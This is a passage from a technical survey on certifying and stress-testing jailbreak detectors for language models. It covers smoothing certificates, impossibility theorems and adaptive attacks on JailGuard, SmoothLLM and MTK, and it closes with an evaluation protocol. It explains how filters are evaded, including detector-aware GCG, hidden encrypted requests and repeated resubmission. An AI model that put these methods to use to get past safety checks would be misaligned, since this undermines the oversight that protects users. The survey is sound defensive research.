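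Pratap and colleagues tested erase-and-check on their fluent role-play jailbreaks, which fall outside the range its certificate covers. They let it remove up to 10%, 30% or 50% of each prompt from the end. Attacks succeeded 13.16% of the time at all three settings, compared with 13.33% without a defence. In all 1,800 runs, the filter gave every shortened version of a prompt the same verdict, so erasing text never revealed a request that the filter could recognise only without the surrounding text.

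### Certificates for listed synonyms

One way to define a set of prompts by meaning is to list which words may replace which. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) does this for text classifiers, using a table that pairs words whose vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The attacker may replace any or all of the words, provided every replacement is in the table.

The defence makes random copies of the text and takes a vote. In each copy, it replaces every word with one drawn from a set of up to 100 related words. If an attacker changes "good" to "great", the random replacements come from a different set, but the two sets overlap. Let qᵢ be the smallest overlap between the set for word i and the set for any of its listed synonyms. In a text of L words, the share of copies that get a particular label can then change by at most

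1 − q₁q₂…q_L.

If each of ten words has an overlap of 95%, the limit is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.40, so a classifier with two labels needs a majority of just over 90% for the guarantee to hold. If the overlap is 90%, the limit rises to about 0.65 and no majority is large enough.

When a chain of synonyms contains no more than 100 words, the overlap is complete: every word in the chain has the same replacement set, so swapping one for another has no effect on the copies. Larger sets therefore strengthen the guarantee, but they also distort the text more. When Ye and his co-authors limited the sets to 20 words, a film-review classifier was right on 88.5% of reviews and certified on 65.6%. With 100 words, the figures were 88.1% and 81.2%. With 1,000, the two figures were nearly equal, but only because accuracy fell to 67.5%.

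A stronger classifier, based on the language model BERT, was certified on 87.35% of the film reviews. Without smoothing, a synonym attack cut BERT's accuracy from 91% to 20.1%. On a collection of Amazon reviews, a smaller network was certified on only 24.9%.

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, treat replacing a word with a close synonym as a smaller change than replacing it with a distant one. They rank each word's synonyms by similarity and add up the ranks of the replacements, so the closest synonym counts as 1 and the fourth closest as 4. A radius of 200 therefore covers replacing every word of a 50-word text with any of its four closest synonyms. They also derive certificates for moving, inserting and deleting words. Their best certified accuracy averaged 90.2% over four kinds of change, three data sets and two models, a percentage point below the accuracy of the ordinary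 models, but it fell as the radius grew.

The rank sum treats synonyms as points on a line. The closest synonyms of "excellent" may not be those of "good" shifted by one place, so it is unclear how well the radius describes real substitutions. SAFER avoids this problem by comparing the two words' replacement sets directly.

Neither method covers changes outside its list. Ye and his co-authors leave such attacks to future work, and *Text-CRS* excludes whole-sentence paraphrasing, partly on the grounds that it rarely preserves meaning. That was fair for the older attack programs it cites, but language models now paraphrase well enough for attackers to rely on them.

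The list can also be wrong, because two words may be interchangeable in one prompt but not in another. Pairing "shoot" with "photograph" works for "How do I shoot a wedding at dusk?", but it also requires the detector to give the same verdict on "How do I shoot my neighbour?" and "How do I photograph my neighbour?" The *Text-CRS* experiments suggest that such errors are common. ChatGPT compared the original texts with successful attacks by TextFooler, a program that swaps synonyms, and rated the meaning as similar for 85% of film reviews but only 58% of news articles.

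### Rewriting prompts into a common form

A designer could instead rewrite every prompt before judging it. Let c be the rewriting procedure and D the detector. If c always gives the same output for the same input, then

c(x) = c(x′) implies D(c(x)) = D(c(x′)),

because D receives identical text both times. This guarantee is exact. It needs no vote, and the two prompts may differ in every token.

Simple software can already make a detector immune to small changes by converting look-alike symbols to ordinary letters, removing extra spaces and ignoring capitals. Synonyms are harder. If the normalizing function c replaced every word in a chain of synonyms with one representative, the detector would be immune to all the listed swaps. But the chain might run from "kill" to "stop" to "stay" to "live", and then the detector couldn't distinguish "kill" from "live".

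For paraphrases in general, c would have to be a language model that restates each request in a plain sentence. If it turns one of the questions about Rome into "Recommend a book about ancient Rome" and the other into "Suggest a book about ancient Rome", the guarantee no longer applies, because the texts differ by a word. The designer can make matches more frequent by using a coarser form, such as a short list of fields for the task, subject and purpose.

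A coarser form also merges requests that deserve different verdicts. For example, it can reduce both a locked-out owner's prompt and a burglar's to "open a door without the key".

The attacker now targets the rewriting model, either by finding a prompt that it restates as something harmless or by including an instruction telling it to do so. If the protected model answers the original prompt, anything lost in the rewriting still reaches it unchecked. Having it answer the common form instead prevents this, because the detector then checks all the text the model receives. However, the rewriting may also drop the format a user asked for, such as a limerick.

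*The Security Budget of Code-LLM Prompt Hardening* (2026) proves a related limit for programming prompts. Suppose a fixed filter processes a prompt and an altered copy, and a reader can still work out the task from either result with few errors. The two results must then share a minimum amount of information. Rewriting that preserves the task may remove a disguise, but it can't remove the harm if the task itself is harmful.

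### Averaging over random paraphrases

If paraphrases rarely reach the same form, a detector could average its score over many random rewordings. Suppose that D gives every text z a score between 0 and 1. A paraphrasing model produces z with probability P(z) when it receives prompt x, and with probability Q(z) when it receives x′. The averaged scores are

g(x) = Σ P(z)D(z) and g(x′) = Σ Q(z)D(z).

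They can differ by at most the total-variation distance between the two distributions, TV = ½ Σ |P(z) − Q(z)|. The proof is short:

1. The difference g(x) − g(x′) equals Σ D(z)(P(z) − Q(z)).
2. Drop the terms in which Q(z) is larger than P(z). None of them is positive, so the sum can't fall.
3. Replace D(z) by 1, its largest possible value, in the remaining terms. Again the sum can't fall.
4. The sum is now the total amount by which P exceeds Q. Because both distributions add up to 1, Q exceeds P elsewhere by the same total, so each total is half of Σ |P(z) − Q(z)|.
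5. Exchanging x and x′ gives the same limit in the other direction.

Suppose there are only three possible paraphrases, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the first prompt and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for the second. The distance is 0.1, so if the first prompt scores 0.9, the second scores at least 0.8.

Chen and colleagues get the best possible bound by using the least helpful detector, which gives a slightly better result here. This detector would give 1 to the first two paraphrases and 0.5 to the third, for a total of 0.9 for the first prompt and 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.15 = 0.85 for the second.

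The limit in SAFER is the total-variation distance for its random synonyms, and Δ is the distance for random ablation. Both certificates are useful because these distances have a formula. A general paraphrasing model has no such formula, and none of the certificates discussed here gives a useful bound for such a model. Small differences can also accumulate over a text. If the two distributions overlap by 95% at each of 30 independently chosen words, the distance between the distributions of complete texts could be as high as 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 0.79.

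An operator who can read the model's probabilities can estimate the distance between two known prompts by drawing paraphrases of the first and averaging 1 − Q(z)/P(z), counting negative values as 0. With 1,000 draws, the true distance would exceed the estimate by more than 0.04 at most 5% of the time. But a certificate needs the largest distance to any prompt with the same meaning, and nobody can list all such prompts.

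The bound also limits how well the detector can separate attacks from harmless prompts. If a harmful request should score at least 0.9 and a harmless one at most 0.1, their paraphrase distributions must be at least 0.8 apart. A good paraphrasing model would have to bring prompts with the same meaning close together and keep others apart, even when they differ by one word, so it would already need to make the same distinction as the detector.

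Averaging over rewordings has had mixed results. Pratap and colleagues tested Self-Denoised Smoothing, which hides 30% of a prompt's tokens at random, has the model fill the gaps, and takes a vote over seven copies made this way. The attack success rate fell from 56% to 28% on Granite 4.1 but rose from 24% to 36% on Phi-4. They argue that the visible 70% of a role-play prompt nearly determines the rest, so the model reconstructs the attack.

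### Sampling from a stated distribution

Sampling can provide a guarantee without a formula for the distance. A tester draws paraphrased attacks independently from a stated source and counts how many the detector misses. If the detector catches 299 in a row, the tester can say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of attacks from that source, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. If it misses one, the tester needs 473 samples for the same guarantee.

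The Clopper–Pearson bound is the general version, which allows for any number of failures. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses it to put an upper limit on the share of attacks that a guardrail misses. It uses separate examples to write the guardrail's instructions, certify it and run the final test. This separation matters because a designer who compares 20 guardrails on the same attacks may choose one that was just lucky. Dividing the 5% risk of error equally among the 20 allows for this, but raises the number of samples needed from 299 to 597.

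The same method can establish that a model is unsafe. *BEAVER* (2025) first calculates firm upper and lower limits on the risk of each prompt, then samples prompts that combine an ordinary request with an adversarial system prompt. In its privacy test, at least 42% of the adversarial contexts were risky for each of five models, with 95% confidence.

Proving that harm is possible but rare is much harder. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the lower bound is zero whenever the sample contains no harmful output. A sample of 299 harmless outputs is consistent with no risk at all and with a risk of almost 1%. To get the upper limit down to one in a million, a tester would need a sample of about three million outputs, all harmless.

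The samples also have to be independent, and paraphrases often aren't. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to produce 300 variants of 60 attack templates, five per call. Variants of one template are likely to succeed or fail together. If a detector stopped all 300, a cautious tester who wanted to generalise to new templates would count only 60 successes, which gives an upper bound of about 4.9% on the failure rate. The claim would also be limited to paraphrases from one model at one setting, and the paper lists its dependence on that model as a threat to validity.

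The most serious gap is that an attacker doesn't have to draw paraphrases at random. If 1% of paraphrases get past a detector, and that rate is the same for every request, an attacker who tries 299 at random has a 95% chance of finding one that works. The tester needed the same number for the certificate. An attacker who learns from each failure may need far fewer.

*GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports a mild example. A language model repeatedly replaced words in 1,440 jailbreak prompts with synonyms, checking after each round how closely the result resembled known attacks. Within 20 rounds, 16.1% of the prompts had evaded the stage that detects this resemblance. Only 1.4% went on to jailbreak the protected model, compared with 4.9% of the original prompts, perhaps because the changes had also damaged the attacks. However, the rewording process targeted only that one stage and never checked whether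 a reworded prompt still worked as an attack.

### What "same meaning" has to mean

Every guarantee about paraphrase needs a rule for deciding which prompts count as paraphrases. Some rules are easy to check. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) accepts a rewording if a similarity score based on word vectors is at least 0.9 and the length is within 10% of the original. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) uses a panel of three language models to check 25 meaning-preserving and 15 meaning-changing variants of each query. It can certify a decision if enough of the listed paraphrases lead to the same decision, but the certificate covers only that list.

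A similarity score can't define which prompts have the same meaning if the guarantee has to cover every pair of them. Suppose prompts A and B score above 0.9, and so do B and C. A detector that gives both prompts in every such pair the same verdict must also give A and C the same verdict, even if A and C score only 0.7. A long enough series of small edits can lead from a request for a cake recipe to a request for a bomb recipe. If every step scores above 0.9, the detector has to give both requests the same verdict.

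The definition used earlier for choosing variants avoids this problem. It counts two prompts as equivalent if the same verdict is right for both. But if a detector is guaranteed to give equivalent prompts the same verdict, and it classifies one harmful and one harmless prompt correctly, then it classifies every prompt correctly. Proving the guarantee would therefore be as hard as proving that the detector never makes a mistake. A designer has to choose between this definition, which nobody can check, and one that software can check but is sometimes wrong.

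*GenOS* (2026), a framework for certifying systems that generate code, requires each certificate to specify what counts as equivalent at every stage and the probability that the statistical evidence is misleading. A certificate that holds under a fine definition of equivalence also holds under a coarser one, but not the reverse. For instance, a proof that two prompts get the same verdict doesn't show that they get the same answer.

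Context complicates any definition, because "How long does it take to work?" is harmless after a question about yeast but perhaps not after a question about poison. Certifying each message separately would treat both cases the same, so the guarantee needs to cover the whole conversation. Even then, the text may not reveal the user's intent, since an honest and a dishonest user can write the same words.

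When a language model decides whether two texts mean the same, its mistakes affect the guarantee too. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, allow for this when they group a model's answers by meaning, although they add noise only to images. Suppose that there are two groups, and that the judge assigns an answer to the wrong one with probability ε, whichever group is correct. If the judge puts a share of at least q in the larger group, the true share is at least

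(q − ε)/(1 − 2ε).

With q = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, this is about 0.94. It is higher than q because random errors make the split look more even than it is. One-sided errors can reverse the apparent majority. If a judge mistakes 10% of harmful answers for harmless ones and makes no other errors, a true harmless share of 45% will look like 50.5%.

### Theoretical limits on filtering by meaning

Some theorems show that no filter of a certain kind can always judge text by its meaning. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) begin with Rice's theorem, a result about computer programs. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it behaves that way. Since a prompt can contain a program, no filter can correctly judge every prompt by what its program would do. The theorem applies to computers with unlimited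 memory, and Glukhov and his co-authors accept that it doesn't strictly apply to real ones.

Their second result covers responses of limited length. It assumes that the model can put its answer into any reversible code that the user describes, and that a coded version of a forbidden text is also forbidden if the user can decode it. Any permitted response might then be a forbidden one in code, so a filter that doesn't know the code has to allow everything or block everything.

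This proof allows even a code that turns bomb instructions into a remark about the weather, but the user would already need the instructions to write that code. A practical attacker would use something like encryption, which works on any answer but usually produces gibberish that a filter could block. The result also covers only the filtering of responses. Glukhov and his co-authors say they don't prove the same for prompts of limited length.

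Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a limit on prompt filters. Their attacker encrypts a harmful request into digits that look random, then uses the digits to choose the words of an innocent-looking prompt. A model built for this attack recovers the digits from the word choices, decrypts the request and carries it out.

The key to the encryption is the solution of a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to set but slow to solve. One such puzzle is to find the remainder when r^(2ᵗ) is divided by n, where n is the product of two primes. A solver who doesn't know the primes has to start with r and repeat the same step t times, squaring the number and taking the remainder. With r = 2, t = 10 and n = 33, the answer after ten squarings is 16. Someone who knows that 33 = 3 × 11 can divide the exponent, 2¹⁰ = 1,024, by (3 − 1)(11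 − 1) = 20, keep the remainder 4, and calculate 2⁴ = 16. With large enough numbers, a filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve the puzzle in time to read the request.

The theorem therefore assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that the filter is much faster than the model, and that the model contains the decoding procedure. Ball and colleagues concede that such a model may be contrived, but argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked contrived until someone exploited them. They cite the theft of more than $60 million from an Ethereum contract in 2016. If the attacker and the model share a secret key, the result extends to practically any filter, however slow.

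The main theorem does not cover metamorphic detectors such as JailGuard, because they run the protected model itself. JailGuard could still miss an attack that hides a message in an innocent prompt. If every variant changed enough words to destroy the hidden message, the model would answer the innocent prompt each time and the responses would agree. To detect the attack, JailGuard would also have to compare these responses with the response to the unchanged prompt.

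Another theorem covers filters that rewrite prompts. It requires a watermark, a hidden signal in the choice of words, that survives the rewriting. A model that rewrote all paraphrases of a prompt as the same text would erase any such signal, so the theorem doesn't rule out such a model, but building one would still be difficult.

Later papers develop these results. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) restates another theorem by Ball and colleagues, on filtering responses, as a cryptographic security game. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) considers filters with limited computing power alongside safety training that leaves harmful outputs possible.

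All these theorems concern the worst case. They establish that some prompt or some model defeats the filter, but they don't give an error rate for ordinary models and the attacks that people send. A detector that stops 99% of those attacks would be consistent with every one of them. A designer who wants a proof has to restrict the rewordings, the model or the attacker in some way, as each of these guarantees does:

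| Guarantee | What it assumes | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| No change to R tokens alters the verdict | The attacker changes at most R tokens | An ordinary paraphrase |
| No listed synonym alters the verdict | Every replacement is in the table, and the table is right in context | A new sentence structure, an unlisted word, or a word with two senses |
| Prompts with the same common form get the same verdict | The rewriting model gives all paraphrases identical text and keeps what matters | A one-word difference in the output, a lost detail, or an attack on the rewriting model |
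| The average score changes by at most the total-variation distance | Someone can bound the distance for every prompt with the same meaning | A paraphrase that leads to very different rewordings |
| With 95% confidence, fewer than 1% of paraphrased attacks succeed | The tester draws 299 independent samples from the stated source and sees no failures | An attacker who selects a paraphrase or uses another source |

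## Testing the detector against an attacker who knows it

JailGuard caught 86% of the attacks in its test collection, but those attacks targeted an undefended model. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs prompts against it. Even without using that knowledge, an attacker can improve the odds by trying several prompts. If a detector misses 14% of attacks and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one prompt gets through is 53% with five prompts and 78% with ten. An attacker who understands why the detector misses some attacks can raise those odds further.

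### What an evasion exploits

An attack may be stable under the mutators, so that no relation breaks. A harmful request doesn't require a fragile prompt, and an attacker who expects a detector to alter the prompt has a reason to look for one that still works after alteration. In research on image classifiers, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten detectors and concluded that the properties people had believed intrinsic to adversarial images were not. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless describe low robustness as inherent in attack prompts.

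Other requests, like the story writer's question about smuggling, are so close to the boundary of the model's policy that the model answers every variant. A detector that uses the model's own responses as its standard can't correct that policy. The developer has to decide what the policy should be, then retrain the model or add a separate classifier.

An attacker can also manipulate how a detector chooses what to mutate. JailGuard's targeted mutators concentrate on the sentences with the highest word counts, and semantic smoothing uses a trained network to pick a rewrite for each prompt. If the attacker can influence that choice, the strongest changes fall on text that doesn't matter to the attack. The damage is limited as long as the rest of the prompt is still changed somewhat.

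Finally, the detector may miss a broken relation because the component that compares or judges the responses makes a mistake. Refusal phrases and averaged word vectors can misrepresent a reply. A language model acting as judge reads text that the attacker has influenced, so it can be attacked too.

An attack that exploits one of these weaknesses is no test of the others.

### The test of JailGuard

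Zhang and colleagues tested only how the detector chooses what to mutate. They added innocent text to 200 attack prompts from their collection so that the detector would choose the wrong sentences when it used the word counts. They then ran four mutators, one at a time, on the original and adapted prompts.

| Mutator | Original attacks detected | Adapted attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted replacement | 90% | 84% |
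| Targeted insertion | 84% | 82.5% |
| Random replacement | 82% | 80% |
| Random insertion | 80% | 78.5% |

The drops range from 1.5 to 6 percentage points (3 to 12 prompts). The two random mutators don't choose sentences, yet they also lost 1.5 to 2 points, so some of the loss must come from chance or from the added text. Misdirection therefore explains perhaps four points of the drop for targeted replacement and none of it for targeted insertion.

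This is decent evidence that an attacker gains little by fooling the word counts. But it is hardly evidence about adaptive attackers in general, because the researchers didn't search for prompts that survive the mutators or try to fool the comparison of responses. They also left out JailGuard's default mixture of mutators and didn't rerun any harmless prompts. They don't report checking that the adapted prompts still worked as attacks. If the extra text had stopped some of them from working, the model would have refused every variant, and JailGuard would have counted those prompts as detections.

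The JailGuard paper argues that attackers can't know which characters the detector will change. But an attacker can still search for prompts that do well on average over many random changes. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) reports that researchers overcame an image defence based on random transformations in this way, by applying the same transformations during the attack.

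### The tests of the smoothing defences

Robey and colleagues tried harder to attack their own defence, SmoothLLM. GCG, the search program that adds a string of characters to a request, needs gradients, which show how a small change in the input would affect the output. SmoothLLM has no usable gradients because it changes whole characters and takes a vote, so the researchers built a differentiable stand-in that smooths over tokens. They ran GCG against the stand-in and tried the resulting prompts on the real defence, using ten altered copies of each prompt. These prompts were no stronger than ones made for an undefended model. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports the same result with the same settings.

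This may be because SmoothLLM is hard to beat with strings of this kind, or because the stand-in was too different from it for the attack to transfer. Changing a character can split a word into quite different tokens, and smoothing over tokens may not reproduce that effect well. The test also provides no evidence about attacks written in fluent English, which already got past SmoothLLM fairly often without any adaptation.

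Robey and colleagues also argue that the attack takes far more queries than the defence. GCG uses about 256,000 queries to produce one string, whereas SmoothLLM typically uses no more than 20 to check a prompt. They put the difference at five to six orders of magnitude, but 256,000 divided by 20 is 12,800, which is about four. The defender's advantage is also smaller than this ratio suggests, because the attacker can reuse a string once it is found, while the defender has to check every prompt. With ten copies per prompt, a service would use as many queries as the attacker after 25,600 prompts, nearly all of them harmless.

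Lin and colleagues took a simpler approach with Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing, rerunning PAIR, in which a language model keeps rewriting a request, directly against each defended system. Each cell gives two attack success rates, first for prompts prepared against the undefended model and then for PAIR run against the defended one. The last two defences use the trained network to choose rewrites.

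| Defence | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Qwen2.5 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase-and-check | 6% → 12% | 2% → 2% | 6% → 6% | 8% → 10% |
| SmoothLLM | 52% → 60% | 6% → 8% | 24% → 28% | 34% → 40% |
| Semantic smoothing | 22% → 28% | 4% → 4% | 14% → 16% | 24% → 22% |
| Disrupt-and-Rectify | 20% → 22% | 2% → 2% | 10% → 12% | 12% → 16% |

Lin and colleagues call their method's performance under adaptive attack remarkable, but each test used only about 50 prompts, so the rise from 20% to 22% on Vicuna is a single extra success. Semantic smoothing on GPT-3.5 appears to do better against an adaptive attacker than a non-adaptive one. This must reflect chance or a weak search, because an informed attacker can reuse the prompts from the non-adaptive attack.

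The search was probably weak. PAIR received the defended system's final answer, which was either a reply or a refusal. It did not receive the number of copies the model had refused, so it couldn't distinguish a prompt that nearly won the vote from one that failed on every copy. PAIR's goal also did not account for the vote or the rewriting.

AutoDAN-Turbo's prompts, prepared without any knowledge of the defence, succeeded against Disrupt-and-Rectify on Vicuna 38% of the time, compared with 22% for the adapted PAIR. The researchers could have rerun this stronger attack against the defended systems too. They didn't adapt GCG because their pipeline isn't differentiable. That makes gradient-based attacks harder to run, but it doesn't make the defence secure, and Robey and colleagues had already shown one way to try them against such a pipeline.

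Results on other defences give good reason to distrust low attack success rates from tests like these. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 published defences by fitting their attacks to each one. Their success rates were above 90% for most of the defences, although most of the original evaluations had reported rates near zero.

### A detector tested against attacks on its own signal

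*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) goes further than the JailGuard paper, which is by a different group. Its detector, MTK, makes no variants, so stability under rewording isn't enough for an attack to evade it, but MTK needs access to the model's internal activity.

MTK stores the activity that 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts produce in each layer of the model. When a new prompt arrives, MTK ranks all 1,600 by how close they are to it in each layer, then averages the ranks of the ten closest harmless ones. If the 40 closest prompts are all harmful, for example, the harmless ranks start at 41 and the average is high. A harmless prompt should stay near other harmless prompts in every layer, whereas a jailbreak tends to start near harmful requests and move towards harmless ones in later layers. An isolation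 forest, the method that NegBLEURT Forest uses on responses, flags unusual sequences of these averages across the layers.

To attack MTK and four rivals, the researchers gave GCG a second goal. Ordinary GCG minimises a loss, a number that falls as the model becomes more likely to comply. The adapted version minimises

(1 − λ) × compliance loss + λ × detection loss,

where λ sets how much effort goes into evading the detector. For HiddenDetect, which measures how closely a prompt's internal activity resembles a typical refusal, the detection loss is that resemblance. MTK's ranks have no usable gradient, so the researchers used a substitute that pulls the prompt towards the stored harmless prompts and away from the harmful ones.

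They set each detector's threshold to flag about 5% of ordinary harmless prompts. These are the results on Llama 2:

| Detector | Ordinary GCG attacks detected | Adapted attacks detected | Estimated share that worked undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% | 78% |
| SaP | 73% | 0% | 62% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 12% | 50% |
| HSF | 38% | 28% | 48% |
| MTK | 95% | 76% | 17% |

On Vicuna, MTK detected 85% of the adapted attacks, while the four rival detectors detected none. The rivals' failure makes the test more convincing because it shows that the attack method can defeat a detector. The tests of JailGuard and Disrupt-and-Rectify had no such check.

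The figures for MTK probably still understate what an attacker could do. The last column is the share of attacks that worked multiplied by the share that went undetected, which equals the share that did both only if the two are independent. In one setting on Llama 2, 38% of attacks worked and 48% evaded MTK. The product is 18%, but the true share could be anything from zero to 38%. The researchers should have counted the attacks that did both.

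They also report that MTK detected 85% of attacks on average over three detection losses and nine values of λ. That average includes settings no attacker would use, because the attack never worked in them. In one version, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.3 cut the share of working attacks from 75% to zero. The best compromise may lie below 0.1, the lowest value they tried against MTK.

The sample may also be small. Nearly all the detection rates for two of the three losses match multiples of 1/21, such as 76%, 81% and 95%. This suggests about 21 attacks per setting, although the paper describes a test set with 500. If MTK detected 16 out of 21, its true detection rate could easily be anywhere from 53% to 92%.

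MTK flagged 2% of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about making a bomb-shaped cake. SelfDefend, a defence that checks prompts with a second language model, flagged 55%. But 200 of MTK's stored harmless prompts came from the same benchmark as the test prompts, so it may do worse on similar prompts from other sources.

Flagging 5% of harmless prompts is also far too much for most services. When the researchers lowered the limit to 0.1%, MTK detected 19% of ordinary GCG attacks, down from 93%. They don't give a figure for adapted attacks at 0.1%, but they acknowledge that a stronger attack might keep a prompt's activity close to that of harmless prompts in every layer.

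### Whether detecting attacks is easier than resisting them

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detection is closer in difficulty to robust classification than it seems, even though a detector only has to notice that something is wrong, while a robust classifier has to give the right answer anyway.

In his setting, a detector either labels an input or raises an alarm. It is robust up to distance ε if it labels the clean input correctly and, for every input within ε of it, either gives that same label or raises an alarm. One can turn any such detector into a classifier that gives the right label up to distance ε/2 without using alarms.

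Take a spam filter that is robust to six changed tokens, and suppose an attacker changes three tokens in a spam message.

1. Run the detector on the altered message. If it gives a label, that label is "spam", because the message is within six tokens of the original.
2. If it raises an alarm, search all messages within three tokens of the altered one for any that the detector labels.
3. The search must succeed, because the original message is within three tokens and gets a label.
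4. Whatever the search finds is at most 3 + 3 = 6 tokens from the original, so its label must also be "spam".

The same idea explains why a code that can detect a certain number of transmission errors can correct half as many. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust to ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust to ε. Neither construction is practical, because there are about 2 × 10¹⁹ ways to change three tokens in a 100-token message with a vocabulary of 50,000.

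The theorem is still useful for checking whether a claim is plausible. Tramèr used it to convert the published results of 14 image detectors into the classifiers they implied, and 12 of these would have been far better than any known classifier. One detector's results implied a classifier with 75% accuracy under attacks for which the best known classifier reached 30%. Either the detector was an unrecognized breakthrough, or its tests were too weak. Tramèr thinks the main reason is that most of the detectors had not been tested against adaptive attacks. Certified results, which can't be inflated in this way, fitted the theorem closely. A certified detector handled 37% of images at one distance, and a certified classifier handled 39% at half that distance.

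The proof also applies to text if distance is measured as the number of changed tokens. It then covers only small changes, because changing a single word can turn a request about bombs into one about cakes.

For paraphrases, the difficulty is step 4, which relies on the triangle inequality. This says that the distance from A to C can't exceed the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. A rule that counts two prompts as paraphrases if their similarity score is above 0.9 doesn't have this property. Tramèr points out that the proof fails for attacks whose size isn't a true distance, such as patches stuck on an image. Nobody has a software-checkable definition of "same meaning" that is exact, so that any two paraphrases of a prompt are also paraphrases of each other. With such a definition, the argument would work, and without its factor of two. A search through the paraphrases would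 find one that the detector labels, and that label would be right.

The theorem also matters less for jailbreaks than for injections. A spam filter has a right label to recover, so raising an alarm is a third option, distinct from giving the right or wrong label. With a jailbreak, the right decision is to refuse, and an alarm usually leads to a refusal too. A detector that reliably raises the alarm for every disguised version of a harmful request has therefore classified them all correctly. For both kinds of attack, a defender has little reason to expect detection to be much easier than building a model that resists the attack.

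### Sending the same prompt again

If the detector draws new random changes each time, an attacker may succeed by resubmitting the same prompt. Lucas and colleagues call this the "Nag Factor". If a defence makes the right decision on an input with probability p, and each attempt is independent, it is right N times in a row with probability pᴺ.

Suppose the model refuses half of all variants of an attack. On average, it will then comply with all eight variants once in 256 attempts, and JailGuard will miss the attack. Someone who sends the prompt 100 times has a 32% chance of getting through at least once, and 500 times gives an 86% chance.

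In tests on small photographs, Lucas and colleagues found that randomised smoothing became less robust than a version with fixed noise as the number of attempts grew, even when it took a vote among 100 noisy copies of each image. Fixing the noise had little effect on robustness to a deliberate search if the vote used about five copies or more. It did reduce the accuracy of another defence, which adds noise to an image and then removes it. That defence classified 88% of attacked images correctly with fresh noise, 83% with two alternating noise patterns and 67% with one.

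A prompt detector could generate its random changes from the prompt and a secret key, so the same prompt always gets the same variants. An attacker would then gain nothing by resending a prompt unchanged, but changing one comma would produce new variants, so the operator would also have to limit how many flagged prompts an account can send.

### A test protocol

A test that avoids the weaknesses above could run as follows.

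1. Fix the whole system first, including the model version, mutators, number of variants, judge and threshold. Measure the false-positive rate, and keep the same threshold for the attacks. If the defender later repairs a weakness, repeat both measurements.
2. Give the attacker the code and all the settings, except secret keys. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who can inspect the model, those who can see its output probabilities and those who see only its text. Test each type that could occur in practice, and state which was used.
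3. Include the detector in the attacker's objective. The search should receive the divergence or the share of refused copies, and not just the final decision. Run separate attacks on the stability of the prompt, the choice of what to mutate and the judge. Use at least one method that doesn't need gradients.
4. Count a success only when the same prompt passes the detector and gets a harmful answer in the same run. People should check a sample of the answers, since a judge may have mistaken a confused reply for a harmful one.
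5. State the query budget and report the success rate at several points along it. If the rate is still rising at the end, the budget was too small. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence isn't secure if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in a day. Add the ordinary, unadapted attacks to the attacker's pool, so that the adaptive result can't come out lower than the ordinary one.
6. Use new random changes for each query during the search, then test the final prompts on draws that the search never saw. Report the chance of success for one submission, ten and 100. Lucas and colleagues also recommend testing a version with fixed randomness, because it is easier to tell whether an attack on it has failed for a good reason.
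7. Include human testers who know how the detector works. Nasr and colleagues recruited more than 500 people through an online competition, and they report that skilled people still find attacks where automated methods fail.
8. Give the number of requests behind each rate. If none of 50 attacks succeeds, the true rate for that attacker could still be almost 6%, and a more capable attacker could do better.
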